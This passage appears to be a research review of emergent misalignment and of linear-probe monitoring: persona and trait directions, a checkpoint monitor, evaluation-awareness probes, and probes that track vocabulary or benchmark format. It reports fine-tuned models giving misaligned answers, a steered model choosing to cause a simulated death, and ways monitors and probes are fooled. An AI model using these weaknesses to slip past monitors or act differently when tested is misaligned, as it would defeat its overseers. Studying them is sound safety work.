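Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped personality traits inside models, including the Big Five, the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), evil and sycophancy. The map stayed much the same after harmful fine-tuning. They also introduced the Semantic Valence Vector, a direction meant to isolate how socially good or bad a character is. Removing such valence directions raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to below 3%. Vectors built in the original model also worked, without adjustment, in versions of it that had undergone harmful fine-tuning.

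This result appears to contradict the earlier experiments, in which removing a direction lowered misalignment. The results may differ because the activations had different readings before removal. Removing a direction sets the reading to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. Suppose positive readings mean a better character. Removal then moves a usual reading of +3 three units towards the bad end, and a usual reading of −3 three units towards the good end. Many fine-tuned models still give mostly acceptable answers, so their usual readings could well be positive, in which case removal would lower them.

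The results support the idea that harmful training leaves the model's representation of good and bad characters intact but changes how the model uses it. They don't show that the vector isolates moral character, because a general good–bad direction like the one found in word vectors could have similar effects.

### Watching seven traits during training

If harmful training moves a model along known directions, a developer could monitor that movement instead of repeatedly testing the model's answers. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this approach in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used contrasting system prompts to build directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

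Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations just before it answered. The change in the reading for trait t at checkpoint k is

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·dₜ

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at that checkpoint, h̄₀ is the average before training and dₜ is the trait's direction. A regression for each model then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

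One axis explained 78.6% of the variance in how the seven trait readings changed across training runs. Movement along it mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Overlap between the trait directions accounts for some of this, but one axis still dominated after Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap. In the whole activation, rather than the seven readings, the main direction of change explained 37–78% of the variance, depending on the model.

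They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, with 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous:

| Input and type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis only, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
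| Evil persona vector, ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the change, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can respond to thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum can't capture. The best monitor therefore combines linear readings in a non-linear way. Ridge regression, which is linear, missed about nine times as many dangerous checkpoints as the random forest when given the same seven readings.

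The size of the change alone reached an AUROC of 0.959, which suggests that much of the task was separating models that had changed a lot from those that had changed little. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, training models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. This indicates that the pattern across traits carries information beyond the size of the change. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

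The monitor works less well as an early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its main benefit is that it removes the need to generate and judge answers at every checkpoint. It also needs calibration for each setting. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, even after recalibration.

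### When the training method matters

LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, can have different effects even with identical data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used both methods to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the activations towards the misalignment direction (cosine +0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10). On a separate set of texts, LoRA's cosine was also slightly negative, though full fine-tuning's was still the lowest.

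Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it reuses an existing bad persona that fits the data. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a separate solution. In the 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest LoRA adapter to 1.3% with the largest, which is consistent with this explanation. Smaller Qwen models did not show this drop, and their rates were low with every adapter.

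Bad medical advice, by contrast, caused misalignment with both methods, at 25% for LoRA and 22% for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this dataset is already closer to general misalignment, so even a model with plenty of capacity becomes generally misaligned. Full fine-tuning therefore does not reliably prevent misalignment. The difference between the methods may also be specific to insecure code, since Nghiem and colleagues found that both methods changed the trait readings in nearly the same direction in their dangerous runs, which used other data.

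The effect of suppressing the direction also depends on when researchers do it. In the model that Drake and Eberstadt had fully fine-tuned on medical advice, removing its own direction while it answered lowered misalignment from 21% to 10%, and removing a random direction had no such effect. But steering away from the direction during training raised the finished model's misalignment, from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

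They think training compensates for the steering. As a simplified example, suppose that fitting the data requires a reading of 5 on the bad persona. If the researcher subtracts 3 throughout training, the weights have to contribute 8, and the reading is 8 once steering stops. If the researcher adds 3 instead, the weights have to contribute only 2. Chen and colleagues added persona vectors during training in this way to prevent models from acquiring unwanted traits.

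Setting the reading to zero throughout training differs because the weights can't compensate by producing a larger output along a direction that is always erased. Nadaf did this in Qwen2.5-14B with a small set of directions for reckless versus cautious speakers. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. The intervention may have kept it from learning to act as a reckless adviser at all, not just from generalising the behaviour.

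### One bad character or several?

The simplest theory is that every harmful dataset activates one general "bad character" direction. The alternative is that each dataset's direction has a shared part s and its own part uᵢ. If the separate parts are perpendicular to s and to each other, and equally long, the cosine between any two directions is

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖u‖²)

so a cosine of 0.8 means that 80% of the squared length is shared.

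Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found cosines close to that when the datasets had a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Part of the difference comes from format. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

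Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap even among advice datasets. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The largest overlap after whitening was 0.27, between code and medical advice. Repeated runs on the same code dataset gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the low overlap between datasets.

Vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects, so experiments that transfer a direction from one model to another are more informative than cosine comparisons. Removing the medical direction eliminated most of the misalignment in the model trained on extreme sports. Transfer between code and medical advice worked much less well. In Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, removing the direction from insecure code did not reduce misalignment. In Li and colleagues' medical model, removing the code direction raised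 misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

Models fine-tuned on different advice datasets also appear to use some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model lowered misalignment from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for financial advice and from 42% to 11% for sports advice. These rates come from only nine prompts, and the study did not include insecure code.

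Nadaf makes a stronger case for a shared part that includes code. Nadaf had the original Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in four domains, including code, overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. Adding the shared directions to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, which proves little on its own because every domain used the same contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, and a contrast between writing styles overlapped even more, at 80%.

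These results suggest that misalignment directions have a shared part and domain-specific parts. The shared part is large among advice datasets and much smaller, or missing, between advice and insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Measuring only one general direction could miss those differences.

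Some researchers doubt that a bad character explains emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues found that a model misbehaves more on prompts whose activations, measured before fine-tuning, lie closer to those of the harmful training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model prompted to be evil did not show this pattern consistently, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

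A persona direction is compatible with this argument, which counts only against a persona that is equally active on every prompt. Fine-tuning could move a model far along the direction on prompts that resemble the training data and only slightly on others. Distance from the training data would then predict where the model misbehaves, and the direction would describe how the model's activations change when it does. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a mechanism that could link distance and direction. Because features overlap, training that strengthens one also strengthens harmful features that point in a similar direction.

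In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently, which is harder to reconcile with a single bad persona. If they are right, a high reading on an evil direction could mean that the model has become worse at maintaining any character, including its usual assistant, rather than that it is consistently playing a villain.

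## How the choice of contrast prompts shapes the reading

A direction built by difference in means depends on the prompts that define its two sets, and there are usually many reasonable ways to write them. For an "evil" direction, a researcher could contrast a cruel tyrant with a kind teacher, or a fraudster with an honest accountant. Ideally, both contrasts would give the same direction, but the two sets within a contrast often differ in more than the concept, as in the earlier example of formality. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the usual differences.

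The most thorough test of this problem concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. Researchers build directions for it in the same way as for evaluative properties, although it is not itself a matter of good or bad. They have also used the readings to compare models, which makes any dependence on the prompts easy to see.

### Two studies with different trends

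Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used six contrast sets to build directions for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One set consists of about 200 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Each question appears once with the letter for "yes" as the answer and once with the letter for "no", and the direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two versions. On 400 other prompts, half labelled as testing and half as deployment, this direction separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.816. Across the six contrast sets, AUROCs on these prompts ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, although the model was the same.

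Later studies compared many models using one contrast set. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that readings rise with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did not find this pattern across 11 models. In Gemma 2, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion.

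### Thirty-six framing pairs

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) tests what happens when only the wording of the contrast prompts changes. Noël wrote six framings that tell the model it is in an evaluation and six that tell it it is in real use, then combined them into 36 pairs, with the same task text inside both framings of a pair. For each pair, Noël built a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and used it to score the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies. These scored prompts are called items below to distinguish them from the contrast prompts.

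A model's score is its largest |AUROC − 0.5| across all layers. AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both give 0.2, because a direction that ranks the items in reverse still separates them.

The correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ran from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the framing pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The following three pairs share one evaluation framing, which describes a trial that an oversight team is watching:

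| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, while one who chose the private chat would conclude that they are less aware.

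Correlations based on four models can vary widely by chance. In the private-chat row, the negative correlation comes entirely from the smallest model, because the other three have almost the same score. All six evaluation framings gave positive correlations with some deployment framings and negative correlations with others, but Noël calculates that this would happen 83% of the time if every sign were a coin toss.

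Noël got stronger evidence by fitting each pair's slope separately on two halves of the items. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. Each framing pair therefore produces a repeatable pattern across these four models. That pattern may have nothing to do with size, because with only one model of each size, a quirk of one model cannot be distinguished from an effect of size.

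### How far apart the directions are

The directions also depend on the framing. Noël built each direction twice from separate halves of the task texts, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A direction built from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the one built from all the texts, so collecting more texts would not bring the framings closer together.

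Noël's breakdown of the differences explains the 0.37. Each direction can be written as

dᵢⱼ = s + eᵢ − fⱼ

where s is the part that all 36 pairs share, eᵢ is specific to evaluation framing i and fⱼ is specific to deployment framing j. The shared part accounts for 27.3% of the variance in the directions, the evaluation framing for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%. If the parts are perpendicular, two pairs with no framing in common have a cosine of about 0.27. Pairs that share a deployment framing have a cosine of about 0.59, and pairs that share an evaluation framing about 0.67. Averaging over all possible combinations gives 0.37, as observed.

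A cosine of 0.27 is far above chance for vectors with this many dimensions, so the directions have something in common. They could share a representation of being tested, or of any other consistent difference between the six evaluation framings and the six deployment framings, such as a more official tone.

As with the misalignment vectors, vectors with low cosine similarity can have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of contrast prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was clearly better for steering, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also found a vector that steered successfully on another dataset, though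 it didn't resemble the vector built from that dataset.

The effects of different prompt types matched much less closely on individual test questions, and some were negatively correlated. Two contrast sets can therefore give steering vectors with the same average effect but different effects in particular cases.

### Generalizability theory

Noël used generalizability theory to separate how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the choice of framing. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed this theory for measurements that depend on how someone chooses to measure. In an essay exam, for example, the students are the objects of measurement, and the graders and questions are facets. A grader who takes five marks off every essay leaves the ranking unchanged, but one who favours long essays changes it, because some students gain and others lose. Statisticians call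 this second effect an interaction between student and grader.

In Noël's study, the models take the place of the students, and the framing pairs and items are the facets. If a researcher averages over k framing pairs and n blocks of items, the reliability of the ranking is

Eρ² = M / (M + MP/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, MP is the variance from the model-by-prompt interaction, MI is the variance from the model-by-item interaction, and R is the residual variance. The coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects lasting differences between models. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8. The formula leaves out framings that raise or lower every model's score equally, because they don't affect the ranking. A second coefficient, Φ, includes them and is the right one when the scores' levels matter as well as their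 order.

Suppose M = 1, MP = 8, MI = 0.6 and R = 4, and the items are in four blocks. With one prompt, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 8/1 + 0.6/4 + 4/4) = 1 / 10.15 ≈ 0.10

Other designs give:

| Prompts | Item blocks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 4 | 0.80 |

Adding items barely helps when there is only one prompt, because the interaction term between model and prompt stays at 8 regardless of the number of items. With 40 prompts, that term falls to 0.2, and adding items becomes useful.

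These variances are invented, and Noël's measurements in the Qwen2.5 models were worse. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance in the scores. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item. A ranking from one framing pair had a reliability of 0.018, which unlimited items would raise only to 0.021 and unlimited framings would raise to 0.541.

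The rankings show the same thing. The 36 framing pairs produced rankings of the four models that barely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.066 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). In simulated designs of the same shape where the models really differed, W was typically about 0.74.

Averaging over all 36 pairs raises the reliability to 0.257. Treating the pairs as independent prompts gives 0.629, which is too high because they reuse the same 12 framings. Someone planning a study should therefore consider the number of framings as well as the number of pairs.

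If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framing pairs would give a reliability of 0.8. The differences Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models were so small that adding framings would not be enough without also adding items.

### Choices that published descriptions leave out

The score also depends on details of the code. Anyone reproducing a published score has to decide which layers to include, whether to ignore blank tokens and the marker that starts each text, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël found that the published descriptions specified none of these choices, and wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the descriptions. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single component. Changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

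The text around the prompts also affects the reading. Some studies tell the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen and colleagues used this instruction only when building the direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues also used it when scoring the items. The post reports that adding the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but raised it in the 4-billion version and moved that model's best layer from the first to one near the end. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template, the fixed text that marks each speaker's turn, than with two alternatives.

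### What a direction without content scores

The 400 items used in all these studies are easy to sort into testing and deployment without any concept of a test. Most of the testing items are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real requests from users. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 with shuffled labels. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" to deployment. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* likewise reports that probes for evaluation awareness respond mostly to the standard format of benchmarks.

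The result means that a direction can score well on these items by responding to format. It doesn't mean that word counts beat probes, because the word-count classifier learned from labelled items of the same kind, whereas the directions came from separate contrast prompts.

The score is also inflated because it ignores the sign of the direction and takes the best layer, so even a meaningless direction will usually score above 0. The relevant comparison is therefore with a content-free direction, which goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the concept. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a task with random answers.

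Noël applied this idea to the contrast questions that Manek released, each of which has two versions with different answers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the usual direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The content-free version is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts, the code and the choice of the best layer stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently towards one answer.

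Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, content-free directions averaged 70–116% of the published scores. They scored higher than the published direction in two of the eight cases, both with the 7-billion-parameter model. Its published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.211 was clearly above the content-free average with one format (0.148) but barely above it with the other (0.206). Manek's released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published scores. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average with both formats.

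A random direction can do this well because the two groups of items differ along many directions at once. If δ is the difference between the groups' average activations and V is the total variance within the groups, summed over all entries, then a random direction typically separates the groups by d′ standard deviations, where

d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / V and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

If the ratio is 0.06, d′ is about 0.25 and the AUROC is about 0.57. At a typical layer, the AUROC predicted from Noël's measurements is 0.570, and the observed value was 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the AUROC further.

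Nguyen and colleagues also tested random directions and got an AUROC of only 0.517. But they used the layer already chosen for the real probe instead of searching for the best layer for the random directions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In Noël's tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, content-free directions averaged AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.72. The two studies can't be compared directly, but an AUROC of 0.7 means little without a content-free score from the same models and items.

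Subtracting the content-free score does not fix the measurement. In a separate analysis of seven models, expressing each score as its distance from the content-free average raised reliability from 0.123 to 0.484, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below that average. The corrected score therefore ranked models more consistently, but partly by how far their directions scored below meaningless ones.

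Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example of the same problem. Language models graded short texts and, by design, favoured longer ones. Their combined grades had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed closely with human graders, but the bias showed only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human grades with text length.

### Which published claims survived

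Noël reanalysed both scaling studies using their released data. Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that readings rise with model size held up. The correlation fell only from +0.600 as published to +0.561 after Noël subtracted the advantage that comes from choosing the best layer. Noël could not test content-free directions in these 15 models, because that would have required running them all again, so the claim has passed only the weaker check.

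Manek's main claim was that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late to early as models grow. Noël concludes that the data can't show whether the shift is real, because many layers have almost the same AUROC and the position of the best one is unstable. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%.

Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen models because the small ones had unusually high readings, and they suspected this was because the models had seen test data during training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Noël argues that exposure to test data should affect the readings whatever the framing. The high readings alone therefore don't show whether the training data or the contrast prompts caused them.

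Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their prompts, since both published correlations fall within the range of correlations from the 36 pairs. The experiment shows that wording can make the correlation positive or negative, but it does not show that wording caused this disagreement. Both studies appear to have used the same 203 contrast questions from Nguyen and colleagues. They tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the opposite trends.

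### How far the finding reaches

The figures of 0.8% and 0.018 come from four small Qwen2.5 models, which leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ. Estimates from so few models are very rough. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Reliability also depends on the models chosen, because no method could reliably rank these four if they are about equally aware of tests.

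Noël therefore repeated the experiment with two further sets of models, which included sizes up to 32 billion parameters:

| Models | Sizes tested | Correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

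The reliability for Qwen2.5 differs slightly from the earlier 0.018 because Noël recalculated it the same way for all three sets. In all three, both signs appeared and the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models, but the effect sizes varied a great deal. In OLMo-2, five of six framing pairs gave a positive correlation, and about ten pairs would be enough for a reliability of 0.8.

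A more basic objection is that the 36 pairs may not all measure the same thing. Kishore argues that a rewording that changes what is measured creates a new instrument, not just a new prompt. A private chat and an agent's unfinished job are different situations, and a model could reasonably represent them differently. On this view, Noël mixed several contrasts and found disagreement among them.

Noël replies that researchers have no established way to choose a contrast, and that published papers report the result as a property of the model whichever contrast they used. This is a convincing criticism of how researchers report scores. But the experiment didn't include careful rewordings of a single contrast, such as ten descriptions of the same private chat, so it doesn't show whether those would agree much better.

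Noël's conclusion is about the estimator, the procedure that turns activations into a score, and not about whether models represent being in a test. A model could represent this or another concept clearly even if the directions capture it badly. Noël also tested directions for refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions. Across both concepts, only three of 11 combinations of model and concept scored clearly above their content-free directions. Nobody has yet run the full crossed design on persona or valence directions, so the size of the prompt effect there is unknown.

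### Why prompt wording mattered less for word axes

Wording doesn't always have such a large effect. Kozlowski and Boutyline collected activations for each word from four prompts, including a request for a definition and a question about associations. They report that all four performed similarly.

The two results are compatible because the wording had a different role in each study. Suppose that an activation is roughly the sum of a part p from the surrounding prompt and a part from the word. A word axis then subtracts

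(p + good) − (p + bad) = good − bad

and the prompt cancels. In Noël's experiment, the task text t is the same on both sides and the framings differ:

(evaluation framing + t) − (deployment framing + t) = evaluation framing − deployment framing

The task text cancels out here, so Noël's directions barely changed when the texts did. For word axes, the equivalent of changing the framing would be changing the antonyms. Word axes are much more sensitive to that change, and those that Liu and colleagues built from only a few pole words were unstable.

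The studies also compared different things. Kozlowski and Boutyline ranked 360 words within one model, and words like "thief" and "peace" lie far apart on a good–bad axis. Noël ranked four models whose average scores across all the framings differed by only 0.023. The same shift in scores would change the ranking of the models far more than the ranking of the words. Wording also mattered little in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), where the choice of prompt accounted for a small part of the variance, but that study used language models as the measuring instrument rather than the object of measurement.

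Comparing texts within one model may therefore be more reliable than comparing models. But a researcher still has to vary whatever the subtraction doesn't cancel, which for persona vectors means the instructions that describe the trait and its opposite.

### A direction for automated grading

A direction can be hard to name from its contrast prompts. In an exploratory steering experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, researchers contrasted prompts in which a script would check the answer with prompts in which a human would. Steering towards the script made the model behave worse on several safety tests. In a simulated scenario where it could cause a person's death, it did so in 84% of runs with fairly strong steering towards the script and in 14% with equally strong steering towards the human. The researchers suggested that models may have a ruthless persona for tasks that a program grades.

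Much of the direction's effect may come from the word "human", which a model could associate with warmth and honesty even where nobody is grading anything. In a follow-up, a reader built a direction by contrasting machines with humans, without mentioning evaluation, and it had a cosine of 0.54 with the original direction. A direction for the mere mention of grading had a cosine of 0 with the original.

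The contrast prompts also differed in what was being judged, since the script checked whether an answer was correct while the human judged how good it was. A direction for correctness versus quality had a cosine of 0.76 with the original machine–human direction. After the overlap between the two was removed, steering with what remained of each still changed the rate of lethal choices, from 32% to 74% for machine versus human and from 22% to 92% for correctness versus quality. A random vector of the same length changed the rate from 54% to 36%.

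Distance from "human" probably doesn't fully explain the effect. The original researchers also built a direction by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering away from the human along this direction did not increase misbehaviour in the simulated scenarios. The effect seems to depend on something in the script side of the contrast, which could be automation, a single correct answer or the suggestion that the task is only a game. Further contrasts that vary one of these at a time could separate their effects.

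## How probes pick up vocabulary and format

If the words or layout of the training texts predict the label, such as harmful or harmless, a linear probe can score well by using those cues alone. To find out how often this happens, researchers have removed the cues, reversed them, or made them equally common under both labels.

### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

Suppose a probe for malicious requests reads two coordinates. The first tracks intent, and the averages for malicious and benign requests differ by one standard deviation. The second tracks alarming vocabulary, and the averages differ by four. If the coordinates vary independently within each group and follow bell curves, the best linear rule weights each coordinate by its gap:

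score = 1 × intent + 4 × vocabulary

The spread of this score within a group is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12. Dividing the gap between the groups' average scores by this spread gives d, and the AUROC is again Φ(d/√2):

| Test texts | Vocabulary gap | Score gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same source | 4 | 17 | 0.998 |
| Alarming words equally common in both groups | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Alarming words mostly in the benign texts | −4 | −15 | 0.005 |

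As in the earlier formality example, testing on held-out texts from the same source doesn't reveal the probe's reliance on vocabulary, because those texts have the same vocabulary gap. A probe that used only the intent coordinate would score 0.76 in all three rows. The activations therefore contained information about intent, but training gave most of the weight to vocabulary because it was the better predictor.

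The AUROC in the last row is far below 0.5. At 0.1, a malicious text scores lower than a benign one in 90% of pairs. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 0.5, so at 0.1 the probe still separates the groups well, but a monitor using it would rank the benign texts as the most suspicious. Reversing the sign would give 0.9, but a researcher needs labelled examples from the new setting to know that the sign is wrong.

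### Removing the revealing words

*The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent by removing the words that best predicted the label. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models, and the paper concludes that such probes are largely sophisticated keyword counters.

A fall this large is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. But if the groups had differed only in those words, removing them should have left an AUROC near 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the edited malicious prompts still differed consistently from the benign ones, in the opposite direction. The editing may have caused this, for example by leaving the malicious prompts with fewer meaningful words than the benign ones. The paper's second test avoids this problem by using malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had trouble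 with these too, and in a small pilot study, training on such pairs helped substantially.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious questions from ordinary instructions, using the last token's activation in the final layer. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o make the malicious questions harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of the new questions as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they classified 83–100% as harmless.

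Single words also caused errors. The probes flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process.

The probes also made the opposite error, detecting at most 43% of malicious prompts from two datasets that Wang and colleagues had left out of training. Both errors make sense if the probes had learned to recognise particular collections of prompts. The recovery after rephrasing is also less informative than it looks, because a probe that treats every unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would recover in the same way. The experiments show that these training sets produced probes for phrasing, but they leave open whether the models represent harm, because Wang and colleagues did not train a probe on malicious and harmless questions with the same phrasing.

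### Separating format from context

The main shortcut for probes of evaluation awareness is format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates format from context with a 2×2 design, in which evaluation and deployment prompts each appear in a benchmark format and a casual one. The benchmark-format evaluation prompts came from standard benchmarks, and the casual ones came from the opening turns of a dialogue-reasoning dataset. The deployment prompts were real user requests, some of which a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

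The study trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against casual requests, and another on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
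| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications tracked the format almost perfectly and did not depend on the context. Length can't explain this, because the study matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and casual requests used in training. A formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in academic prose without a benchmark layout.

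An accidental leak at first hid part of the format effect. The rewriting model had filled in answers to some of the requests, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing the answers raised the figure to 94–95%, which shows that leaked text can lower a probe's score as well as raise it.

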